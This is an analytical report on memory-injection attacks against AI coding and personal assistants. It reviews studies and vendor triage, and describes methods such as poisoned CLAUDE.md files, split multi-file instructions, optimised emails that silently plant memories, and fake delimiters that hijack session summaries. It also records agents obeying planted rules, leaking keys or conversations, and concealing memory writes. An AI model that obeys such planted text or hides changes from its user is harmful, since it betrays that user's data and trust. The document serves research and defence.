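Cisco had to run a program to write to Claude Code's memory. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tried to do it with text alone. They asked the assistant to answer a quiz question that had a rule hidden in it. One rule was to invite a certain address to every new calendar event. In a new session, they asked the assistant to create an event and checked whether it invited that address. Other rules concerned emails, shared documents and forms.

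The researchers combined 30 questions with four rules and presented each combination as text, a PDF and an image, for a total of 360 samples. Claude Code stored the rule in 66.9% of trials and later followed it in 81.7%. The second rate evidently covers only trials that began with the rule in memory, since it is higher than the first. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 55% of attempts would succeed from start to finish.

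These figures don't apply to Claude Code as most people use it. Huang and colleagues ran it with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba instead of Anthropic's, and they tested it on simulated office work instead of programming. The software around the model did not prevent the memory write in these tests, but Anthropic's models might have refused more often.

Both wording and format affected how often attacks succeeded. Claude Code stored 83% of rules phrased as if the user were speaking ("please help me...") and 48% of those phrased impersonally. Plain-text attacks succeeded in 91% of trials and image attacks in 48%.

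Huang and colleagues also tested a reminder not to save rules from outside sources without confirmation, which they placed before and after the user's request. For the calendar rule, this cut the rate of successful writes from 83% to 7% for PDFs, but only from 97% to 84% for plain text. A similar reminder did not help once the rule was in memory, and Claude Code still followed the rule in 97% of trials.

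In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's own models and had more trouble with the write step. Their early attempts to make Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, change trusted files with instructions in outside text did not readily succeed, though they don't report a success rate. They also targeted different files, ones that users normally maintain, such as CLAUDE.md, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

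### When the note is already there

Gadgil and colleagues therefore planted the instructions by hand and measured the effects. This matches the situation after an attack like Cisco's, or after a user copies someone else's CLAUDE.md from the internet without reading it closely. They built a workspace for a fictional programmer and gave each model ordinary tasks, with ten trials per test.

One planted instruction told the assistant to add code that prints the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Another told it to use an old software package with known security holes. The last told it to recommend an Amex credit card whenever the user asked about money.

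| Assistant and model | Added the key-reading code | Installed the unsafe package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The more capable model of each pair never added the key-reading code, which is obviously dangerous. Both usually installed the unsafe package, because pinning an old version is normal in a project. GPT-5.2 has a zero in that column because it didn't run the installation, but it still accepted the instruction and copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex loads in every session.

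Results from ten trials can vary a lot by chance. Haiku added the code in 80% of trials in the key test, but in 60% when the researchers repeated the test, under the same conditions, as the first step of a longer sequence.

In that sequence, Haiku added the code in every trial when it got a second programming task. The researchers think it became less suspicious because it had found the same code in a file from the first task. If so, the insecure code had itself become a kind of memory, and deleting the note would not have removed it.

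Opus, by contrast, often recognised a planted instruction and told the user, but seldom deleted it. After the sequences that repeated one attack, the instruction was still in the files in 97% of cases. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable, since an assistant that freely deleted its user's rules would also be dangerous. But the next session might use a weaker model, for instance because the user has reached a usage limit, and that model might obey the instruction.

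### Does a poisoned note make the code less secure?

Cisco's example suggests that a bad note leads to bad code, but a larger test in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) found no clear effect. The researchers wrote CLAUDE.md files that presented safety checks as clutter, in moderate and forceful versions, and gave agents 36 tasks in C and C++. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and the open-source agent OpenCode with two other models. They then ran each finished program on an input known to crash the faulty version.

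The share of secure programs rose in four of the six comparisons, with changes ranging from -8 to +6 percentage points. Of 204 pairs of programs written with and without the file, 30 differed in security. The program written with the file was less secure in 15 of those pairs and more secure in the other 15, as expected by chance. Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a small effect.

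This result may differ from Cisco's because Cisco planted explicit bad advice and asked a question directly about it, while Santos de Moura and colleagues planted a general philosophy and left the agent to decide which checks to leave out of a particular piece of code. Their result makes it doubtful that any vague hostile guideline will weaken a whole project, but it doesn't cover a specific instruction about where to put a key.

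Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had left out extra checks because of CLAUDE.md and warned that bad input could crash the program. Such a warning is useful to a programmer who reads it. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final messages, even when its reasoning described the file as an attack. The code wasn't reliably safer when a model identified the file as an attack. Of 18 sessions where this happened, three produced a less secure program than the one written without the file, and two produced a more secure one.

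*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) examines the same danger in general chat assistants. It tests ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok in five programming languages and concludes that insecure preferences in memory can influence code in later sessions.

### Attacks spread over several files

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, built a set of attacks called ClawTrojan that split a hostile instruction into parts to make it harder to spot. In one example, a project note requires a "diagnostic block" in every release report, and a configuration file later defines that block as text from the user's private notes. Neither file looks very suspicious, but when the user asks for a release report, the assistant copies private text into a shared document.

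ClawTrojan contains 339 attacks and 23 harmless or borderline cases, and about a quarter of them concern coding. The researchers ran it in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. With GPT-5.4, 95.5% of the attack steps succeeded, and every step succeeded in 89.1% of the attacks. Simple injections from two older collections almost never succeeded against the same model.

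The rates are high partly because the researchers tested each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired any that failed before adding it to the collection. The results show that many such attacks exist, but an attacker's first attempt would probably do worse.

Their defence, DASGuard, records where each piece of text came from and stops untrusted text from becoming a lasting instruction. It reduced the success rate to 15.8% for individual steps and 5.9% for complete attacks. When the researchers removed the records of origin, the success rate for steps returned to 92.7%, so nearly all the protection came from those records. This is good evidence for the taint tracking that Rehberger proposed for ChatGPT in 2024. DASGuard also raised the false-positive rate on harmless tasks from about 1% to 13%.

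*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of stored attacks on shopping, travel and finance agents, in 486 cases run on five models. The agents saved the planted text in 77% of trials, and 42% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. Text in a file that always loads reached the later session every time, compared with about half the time for text the agent had to look up. CLAUDE.md and the start of MEMORY.md always load, so on this evidence they are the better targets.

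False facts succeeded in 74% of trials, but attempts to change the agent's preferences succeeded in only 7%. A coding rule can be worded as a fact or a preference. Cisco suggested framing insecure practices as requirements of the project's architecture, which is closer to a fact about the project than to a preference.

### Current defaults

Claude Code's auto memory is on by default, according to *Claude Code Memory*, and users can turn it off with the /memory command. Vaughan reports in *Cross-Session Stored Prompt Injection and Workspace Trojan Backdoors* that Codex's automatic memories, by contrast, are off until the user enables them, and that Codex then waits for a session to be idle before extracting anything from it.

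| Assistant | Notes the agent writes itself | Instruction files in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On by default | CLAUDE.md |
| Codex | Off by default | AGENTS.md |
| Windsurf | Saved without approval in Rehberger's 2025 test | .windsurf/rules |
| Cursor | – | .cursor/rules |
| GitHub Copilot | – | .github/copilot-instructions.md |

This comparison doesn't establish whether the agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot save notes automatically. Both products use instruction files in the project, so a hostile pull request is a possible route for attacks there too. Windsurf may have changed its behaviour since Rehberger's test.

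Vaughan's *Bad Memory*, a commentary on the study by Gadgil and colleagues, describes a Codex setting that prevents it from forming memories in sessions that used the web or outside tools. This is close to Rehberger's rule against saving memories after reading untrusted content. It might not have stopped the Windsurf attack, though, because the hostile comment was in a source file on the developer's own machine. Codex also lets the user mark a project as untrusted, which makes it ignore the project's AGENTS.md.

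Vaughan advises programmers to keep instruction files under version control and check what changed after each session. This works for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, where an added line appears in the project's history like any other edit. But Claude Code stores its automatic notes outside the project folder, so a programmer who reviews every change to the code could still miss a new note.

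## Measured success rates: the MemGhost and GhostWriter experiments

Several studies of coding assistants reported failed attacks as well as successful ones, but few of the disclosures about ChatGPT and Gemini did, so they don't show how often a planted memory works. In 2026, researchers ran memory attacks on personal assistants enough times to estimate the success rate.

### Storage, recall and obedience

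A planted entry does harm only if the assistant stores it, recalls it later and obeys it. The chance of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(recalled, if stored) × P(obeyed, if recalled)

Suppose an assistant stores 90% of planted entries, recalls half of those and obeys half of what it recalls. The attack then succeeds in 22.5% of attempts, but a paper could truthfully report a success rate of 90%, 50% or 22.5%, depending on whether it measures a single step or the whole attack.

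The formula starts with text that has already arrived, so it doesn't account for how many people receive such text. Experimenters also make sure someone later asks a question relevant to the entry, which might never happen in real use.

### GhostWriter: 98% stored, 60% activated

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) of New Mexico State University measured these steps in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, for an attack they call GhostWriter. They simulated an office assistant that reads its user's email and calendar, filled its memory with an ordinary working week of 32 events, and then sent it a message containing a false claim. In one scenario, an outside firm writes that a new colleague handles records and asks the user to include her on proposals. The attack succeeds if the assistant copies her in when the user later has it send a proposal.

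The researchers tested five memory systems from the research literature with four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. They ran each of 16 scenarios five times, which makes 80 attempts for every pairing of system and model.

The assistants stored about 98% of the planted entries. A high rate is expected because these systems save something from nearly every message they process. The few failures came from Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite a message before saving it and sometimes lost the planted claim in doing so.

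The average activation rate was about 60%, but the paper is unclear about what this is a percentage of. It describes activation as measured after retrieval, which would make 60% the last factor in the formula. But it also attributes a comparison attack's low activation rate to its low retrieval rate, which makes sense only if an entry the assistant never recalled counts as a failed activation.

If the 60% covers only recalled entries, the calculation also needs a recall rate. Torres and colleagues give an average of about 94% for the GPT and DeepSeek models, so:

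0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.55

This is probably too high for all four models together, because recall fell as low as 57% with Gemini and 65% with Llama in some memory systems. If the 60% already includes recall failures, the overall success rate is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%, and if it covers every attempt, the rate is 60%. On any of these readings, the assistant stored the attack almost every time, but the attack worked only a little more than half the time.

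Testing only one later request understates what the attacker gains from a lasting entry. With 94% recall and 60% obedience, the assistant would act on a stored entry in about 56% of relevant requests. If requests were independent, the chance of it acting on the entry at least once over three requests would be about 92%. They are not really independent, since a model that ignores an entry once may well ignore it again for the same reason, but the attacker still has a better chance over several requests than with one.

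Activation rates also varied by memory system. ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks as examples to learn from, had rates between 28% and 63%. The researchers think its models treated a planted entry as a precedent rather than an established fact. MemoryOS with Llama had a rate of only 42% because that combination often failed to carry out the user's request at all.

### What the proposed defence prevented

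Torres and colleagues first tried two existing tools for detecting prompt injection. DataFilter caught none of the GhostWriter messages. The other tool, which used ChatGPT as the detector, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made the same request politely or stated it as a fact. A message saying that a colleague has joined the team doesn't look like an attack, and most such messages in a real office are legitimate.

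AM-Sentry, the researchers' own defence, checks whether a message should be stored in memory. In the strictest of its three settings, a language model scores each proposed entry on seven criteria, including whether it could redirect the user's communications and how trustworthy its source is. Ordinary code rejects entries with low scores, and a second model then checks whether the text might have manipulated the first. An optional screen examines entries again when they are recalled and can drop a command that came from an untrusted source.

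The strictest setting alone reduced storage to about 15% on average for three of the models. Llama applied the detailed checklist poorly and still stored 77%. With the recall screen added, the complete attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% of the time on Llama. For A-Mem, the memory system whose results the paper discusses most fully, one measure of answer accuracy usually fell by only 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL's accuracy fell more as the rules became stricter.

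Those results are for attackers who don't know about the defence. *Hidden in Memory*, the study in which GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of planted entries about the user's beliefs and preferences, shows that this knowledge can matter a lot. The researchers added optimised warnings to the system prompt, which cut storage to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6. When they let the attack adapt to the warnings, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored nothing in either test. These numbers don't carry over to AM-Sentry, which works differently, but its 12% was measured against one fixed set of messages, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might exceed it.

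### MemGhost: one email and no second try

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count their MemGhost attack as a success only if the assistant stores the false memory, doesn't reveal this to the user, and acts on the memory in a new session. GhostWriter does not require all three.

The main target was the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files that it can edit with its ordinary file tools. In the paper's example, a user has four unread emails, one of them an attacker's message posing as a note he sent to himself. When he asks for a summary, the assistant summarises only the other three and writes the attacker's false claim into his profile. The user sees only the chat, where nothing looks wrong.

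The planted memories covered health, money, security and daily work. According to one, the user wanted no urgent software fixes released during a "code freeze" without a director's approval. In the next test session, the assistant failed if it delayed a critical security patch to wait for that approval.

The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback, so the researchers did the trial and error beforehand. They trained a small language model to write the emails, tested each draft on an imitation assistant, and rewarded drafts that produced a lasting memory without a visible trace. They used 52 cases for training and 56 new ones for the main test.

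| Assistant and model | Success when checking mail in the background | Success when the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| OpenClaw, MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Agent built with Claude Code's software kit, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent built with Claude Code's software kit, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

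Background checks favour the attacker because OpenClaw reads the mail on a schedule and contacts the user only if something needs attention. MiniMax's figure in the last column is low mostly because its long replies tended to reveal what it was doing. It showed little resistance to the injection itself, storing 98.2% of the entries.

Crude attacks fared much worse against the better models. Handwritten emails that told the assistant to silently save something never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a test that used only such emails would have made GPT-5.4 look safe. The plainest of these emails worked 78.6% of the time when Grok ran in the background.

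GPT-5.4 stored 54 of the 56 entries (96.4%) in the background, and the complete attack succeeded in 49 cases, so the model recalled and obeyed about 91% of the stored entries. With only 56 cases, the true success rate for the complete attack could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 candidate memories directly in OpenClaw's memory and kept the 108 that made GPT-5.4 behave as intended. This is reasonable for studying whether an email can plant a dangerous memory, but it excludes in advance most cases where the model wouldn't act on the memory as intended. If the 92 discarded memories had also failed in the email test, the success rate across all 200 would have been about 47% rather than 87.5%.

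The grading may also have helped the attacker. The same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored drafts during training and judged the final results, so the trained attacker could have learned what that model misses but a human reader might notice.

### The 49% figure

Zhang and colleagues also tried MemGhost on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content. It stored the planted memory in 49% of cases, compared with 96.4% in the background and 94.6% on request for GPT-5.4. The complete attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, but the paper gives no equivalent rate for Meta-SecAlign.

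The exact figure, 49.07%, matches 53 of 108 cases, but no whole number of cases out of 56. The test therefore appears to have included the 52 cases on which the attacker had trained, which may have raised the result. The researchers also do not report how often the same model stored such memories without its special training, so the benefit of that training is unknown. Even so, a model built to disregard outside instructions saved about half of these entries. The model may not recognize an email as an instruction when it presents a claim as useful background.

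The researchers got better results from a much simpler measure, adding a sentence to the user's request that asked the assistant to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. The attack's success rate against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but with Sonnet 4.6 it fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. OpenClaw still stored 67.9% of the false memories, so the request for a report mostly exposed the change instead of preventing it, and the user would have to read the answer and delete the entry. During a background check, no user is present to ask for a report.

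### "Sleeper" memories in commercial models

GhostWriter and MemGhost used assistants built by researchers or enthusiasts. *Hidden in Memory* comes closer to the products most people use because it tries to reproduce how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present documents and memories to their models. It calls a planted entry a "sleeper" because the entry does nothing until a relevant conversation occurs.

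The researchers inserted a reusable piece of hostile text into 700 documents, including news articles, court cases, emails and computer code. In 500, the goal was to change a belief, a preference or a personal fact about the user. In the other 200, it was to change an action, such as where the assistant uploads a finished file. They then tested 400 of these goals in new sessions, with the document gone. The table shows results when the model itself managed the memory, and when the later question was related to the planted entry.

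| Model | False belief stored | Used once recalled | False rule for actions stored | Followed once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |

A high storage rate did not always lead to a high rate of harm. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false belief but used fewer than half of those it recalled. Claude was protected mainly at the storage step, where it often refused openly, but it followed most of the harmful rules it recalled. Wording also affected storage. An older attack, disguised as a user review, got only 4.2% of the false beliefs into GPT-5.5's memory.

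The abstract reports that planted memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of evaluations, but this range applies only to recalled entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a rate is not the success rate of the whole attack. On related questions, the whole attack's success rates across all six models tested were 41.0% to 73.9% for beliefs and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions.

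Multiplying the stage averages doesn't reproduce these totals exactly. For actions with GPT-5.4, multiplying 97% storage, 98% recall and 83% obedience gives 79%, which is higher than any total the study reports. The stages used different sets of goals, and multiplying their rates is exact only when all the rates describe the same cases.

The attacks succeeded far less often on unrelated questions, with overall rates of at most 1% for beliefs and 5% for actions. Part of the difference came from recall, because a separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the planted memory at least 90% of the time for related questions but at most 18% of the time for unrelated ones. Loading every memory into every chat, as ChatGPT's older design did, would remove that obstacle but might not help the attacker much. Even with a false belief in their context, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it in an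 unrelated conversation, though they followed a false rule for actions in 14% and 13% of unrelated tasks, respectively.

### Memory written by a session summary

In many of these tests, the model saved a memory while working for the user. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, shows how an attacker can instead target the summary that some systems write when a conversation ends. Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems.

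The group built a travel chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies building their own assistants. At the end of each session, a language model summarises the user's goals and the chatbot's actions. The service then adds that summary to the chatbot's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep each summary for up to a year.

Unit 42 had a fictional victim give the chatbot a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summarising model's own instructions. The model therefore treated part of the page as instructions and copied the attacker's instructions into memory. In later sessions, the chatbot followed them and silently sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

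The chatbot behaved normally in the original session because the hidden text targeted the summarization step, which hadn't started yet. Keeping web pages out of the summary would have blocked the attack. A rule against calling the memory tool after reading outside text would not have helped, because the attack involved no request to save a memory.

Unit 42 ran this proof of concept with Bedrock's optional Guardrails turned off. Amazon replied that turning them on, with the policy against prompt attacks, gives effective protection. Unit 42 describes the problem as a general weakness of language models, not a vulnerability in Bedrock.

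*Hidden in Memory* reports results for a related design, in which a separate memory manager reads the exchange and decides what to keep. With this design instead of one where the model saves its own notes, the storage rate for false beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5, from 88.6% to 54.2% for Gemini and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude. This suggests that moving memory into the background makes false beliefs harder to plant, but does not make successful planting rare. OpenAI's and Google's background systems may do better or worse.

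### How closely the test agents resemble ChatGPT and Gemini

The assistants tested in GhostWriter were the least like commercial products. They used simulated email tools, ran on small or inexpensive models, and stored something from almost everything they read. ChatGPT and Gemini are more selective, so the 98% storage rate is a poor guide to how often they would store an injected message. The finding that polite, factual messages evade detectors is more likely to apply to them, because it concerns the text of the messages rather than the memory system.

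MemGhost tested software that people use, with a working mail server, and its results are directly relevant to owners of OpenClaw. The emails also worked on two similar assistants, NanoClaw and Hermes, in more than 80% of background cases. But the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not measure whether a spam filter would have stopped it. ChatGPT can behave differently even when it runs the same GPT-5.4 model, because OpenAI restricts some memory writes when apps are in use. A visible "Memory updated" notice would also make the change harder to hide, and the attack counts as a failure if the user can see it.

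The same model can store more or fewer planted entries depending on the software around it. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 stored fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini than in the one modelled on ChatGPT. The setups were approximations, based partly on leaked or inferred system prompts.

The researchers also took attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, as did Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. Claude's rate was 96% on its website, compared with 6.5% for false rules for actions in the main experiment, because the live tests used only attacks that had already succeeded. The results confirm that such attacks usually work on the real sites, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed there.

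The success rate against Gemini is the hardest to judge. The 88.6% and 67.0% storage rates were measured on Google's model in a reconstructed setup, which probably lacked the classifiers and confirmation checks that Google adds to the product. The demonstrations on Gemini itself, from the Einstein document to the spoken question about the name Danny, did not include success rates.

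## How vendors classified the reports

OpenAI and Google judged most of these attacks before anyone had published success rates for them. In triage, a vendor decides whether a report describes a security vulnerability, a safety issue or neither, and how urgent it is. That decision affects which team works on the problem, whether the researcher gets paid and whether the company has committed itself to a fix. Vendors classified similar attacks differently, and OpenAI handled two reports from Johann Rehberger, sent a month apart, in opposite ways.

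### Dates and outcomes

A dash means that neither the vendor nor the researcher appears to have published the information.

| Case | Reported | Classification | Stated reason | Fix | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, false memories | May 2024 | Model safety issue | – | None announced for the memory write | – |
| ChatGPT, SpAIware | June 2024 | – | – | Data leak closed, September 2024 | About 3 months |
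| ChatGPT, Bing links | 10 December 2024 | – | – | None when Tenable published | Over 84 days |
| Gemini, Einstein document | December 2024 | Abuse-related risk | Low likelihood, low impact | Left to the product team | – |
| Gemini, browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | Abuse risk at first, later paid | – | 18 June 2025 | 63 days |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | – | – | Promised, no date | – |
| Gemini, unheard question | 17 August 2025 | – | – | Confirmed 14 November 2025 | 89 days |
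| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | – | – | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| ChatGPT, Tainted Memories | By October 2025 | – | – | None announced | – |
| Claude Code | – | Access allowed by design | Anthropic trusts the user and the user's scripts | Version 2.1.50 | – |

Two of these reports, on the Bing links and Gemini's browsing tool, concern ways of getting data out, not memory writes.

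ZombieAgent has the most detailed timeline. Bugcrowd, which receives reports for OpenAI, asked Radware for more information within two hours and reproduced the attack four days after the first report. The remaining 77 days passed after Bugcrowd had forwarded the report to OpenAI. In late October, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again because Radware had asked for an update.

Tenable emailed its report on the Bing links to OpenAI, which acknowledged it the same day and added another person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable asked for updates six times between 17 December and 4 March, when its timeline ends without an answer. Windsurf acknowledged Rehberger's report within a few days but did not answer his questions until around the time he published.

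LayerX published its report six days after Atlas launched. If LayerX first told OpenAI about the flaw after the launch, OpenAI had less than a week to respond before publication. But LayerX said the attack worked from any browser, so it may have reported the flaw before the launch.

### Two reports from one researcher

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue". In June he reported SpAIware, which used a planted memory to send out the user's conversations, and OpenAI fixed the leak in September. His May post on Embrace the Red already included videos of working attacks, so TechSpot's explanation, that OpenAI's developers paid attention once he had built a proof of concept, can't be complete. The June report also showed data leaving the account.

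OpenAI's security bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In November 2025, its rules excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. Data theft can meet this condition because a server log containing the victim's messages is easy to verify. A planted memory that the user is 102 years old is also easy to verify on the settings page, but OpenAI apparently did not consider it a security impact.

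OpenAI explains in the rules that it excludes model safety issues because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and they often require a good deal of research. It asks people to submit them through a feedback form so that its researchers can use them to improve the model. By contrast, it promises a timely fix for vulnerabilities it has validated.

This wording is older than ChatGPT's memory feature. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted the same explanation when the programme opened in April 2023, a year before the feature became generally available to subscribers. The examples in the rules also suit a simpler chatbot. In each, someone gets the model to say bad things, write malicious code or pretend to be a computer, and that same person receives the answer. The examples are a poor guide to memory injection, because its victim did not write the prompt.

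OpenAI has not published its reasons for closing the May report, and Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand them. The bounty rules most likely explain the closure, but this is an inference.

### Is it a safety issue?

No vendor has publicly made a full argument for the "safety issue" label, but the bounty rules and the products' design suggest one.

When ChatGPT turned the bullet points in a Google Doc into memories, the memory tool worked correctly, but the model mistook a stranger's request for the user's. No single line of code caused that mistake. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify and repair. For example, small changes of wording took Rehberger's browsing attack from unreliable to nearly certain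 to work.

But vendors have found specific things to fix. SpAIware also depended on the model following instructions in outside text, and OpenAI stopped the leak by adding an address check to the Mac app, without having to make the model better at resisting such instructions. By the time Radware tested ChatGPT, OpenAI had also blocked it from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector. That rule had a gap, but it limited memory writes directly. Rehberger's proposal to ask the user before saving anything from outside text would be another such fix.

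Another argument for the label is that the attacker breaks no account boundary. ChatGPT and Gemini store each user's memories separately, the attacker never logs in, and the assistant uses only permissions that its own user gave it. This is true of the document attacks on both products, but it is equally true of cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page uses the victim's login to change something on another site. Web developers have long treated that as a vulnerability. If LayerX's forged request worked as a direct write, most security teams would call the flaw a vulnerability, even though the planted entry would be the same as one from a document.

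The final argument is that the user can see the entry and delete it. The Google Doc and Einstein attacks both triggered a visible notice, and an attentive user could have undone the damage in a minute. The argument is weaker for Windsurf, where Rehberger himself overlooked a few new memories during normal use. It fails for the web page that erased all of a user's ChatGPT memories, because no entry was left to find.

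Being able to undo an attack is a good reason to rate it as less severe, but it doesn't change what kind of flaw allowed it. A company that can restore a vandalised website from a backup within the hour will still treat the flaw that let the vandal in as a vulnerability.

### Is it a vulnerability?

Rehberger argued that the attack damages the integrity of the stored memories and of every later conversation. He wrote that letting untrusted data add or delete memories "has nothing to do with 'model safety'". The memories belong to the user, a stranger chose the change, and the user did not agree to it. The Einstein attack fits this description even though the user typed "yes".

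Intigriti, a bug bounty company, separates security flaws from safety flaws by whether they suit the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method for scoring technical severity. CVSS applies if a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, because that breaches confidentiality. It doesn't fit when a chatbot gives a misleading or biased answer, because the harm is to people, the brand or regulatory compliance.

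Memory injection first alters stored data, which CVSS can score as damage to integrity. The later effect, perhaps three weeks afterwards, may be only a misleading answer. A triage team will see a safety issue if it concentrates on the answer and a vulnerability if it concentrates on the unauthorised write. The second view is more convincing for the document attacks, since the vendor could prevent the answer by preventing the write, and the write is the part that ordinary software can control.

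The persistence of an injected memory strengthens the case for treating it as a flaw in the assistant, but the user's lack of consent matters more. Persistence isn't enough on its own, because a malicious calendar invitation also remains until someone deletes it, and its presence doesn't by itself mean the calendar software is flawed.

The "vulnerability" label fits some cases poorly. With a "Summarize with AI" button, much of the fault lies with the company that mislabelled it, but an assistant that runs the button's prompt without waiting for the user is also flawed.

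The false bank number that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe fits the definition of a vulnerability less well, because the phishing page doesn't instruct the assistant to store it. "Safety issue" is the better label. If this case counted as a vulnerability, so would every false statement an assistant stored, and the term would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

### Anthropic's trusted user

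According to Cisco, Anthropic instead defended Claude Code by saying that it fully trusts the person using the machine and deliberately allows that person's scripts to change settings and memories. Anthropic also holds users responsible for checking any outside packages they bring into their projects.

This is a conventional position in computer security. A hostile program that runs with the user's permissions can already read and change the user's files, and a single application can do little to protect its own files from such a program. The argument applies to Cisco's attack, which needed a script on the machine, but not to the Google Doc attack on ChatGPT, where the attacker supplied only text.

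The weak point is that Claude itself offered to run the installation. Checking every package first is sound advice, but a project can depend on hundreds, and people use a coding assistant partly to avoid doing the setup themselves. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software-security organisation OWASP, one of the people who found the flaw calls it a vulnerability, names it MemoryTrap and stresses how ordinary the steps were. The post links it to ASI06, OWASP's category for attackers' content that poisons an agent's memory and that the agent continues to trust.

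Anthropic changed the product anyway, removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The change is compatible with its position, since a vendor can believe that an attacker crossed no boundary and still reduce what the attacker gains. A report's classification therefore does not reliably predict whether the vendor will act on it. Google likewise first called Gemini's browsing tool an abuse risk and then fixed it within nine weeks.

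### Google's abuse risks

Google classified the Einstein attack as an "abuse-related risk", a category for problems it doesn't consider security vulnerabilities. *Google's Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Under the rules, a security vulnerability needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with the feature, so the company should usually keep the feature and add protections against misuse at scale. For example, an app that lets people look up their contacts is useful, but without a limit on searches, someone could use it to build a database for spam.

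A comparable protection for memory would be to limit how many entries the assistant can save at once, as Rehberger had suggested for ChatGPT. This would stop an attacker from planting many false memories together, but not from planting a single well-chosen one.

The rules explicitly cover prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of their accounts. The Einstein attack changed the account but was visible to the victim. This may have counted against the report, because under the rules an attack's probability depends partly on what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. Impact depends on the possible harm and the number of users at risk.

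Google gave no money for a report rated low in both probability and impact, only a mention in its Hall of Fame. A rating one step higher on either scale would have brought $100 to $500, and the top reward was $13,337.

When Rehberger tested the attack, only paying subscribers had Gemini's memory feature, so relatively few users were at risk. Google soon released the feature to free users, which would raise the flaw's impact under the company's own criteria. Rehberger also objected on his blog, Embrace The Red, that even a rare attack could seriously affect the person it reached. Google's method can only partly account for that, because it rates the danger across a whole product.

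In October 2025, Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, or persistently manipulate the victim's "AI environment". These lists appear to conflict, but Google probably means that it will pay for injections that have one of these effects on the victim, and not for those that only change what the model writes. According to Particle News, an injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home would qualify.

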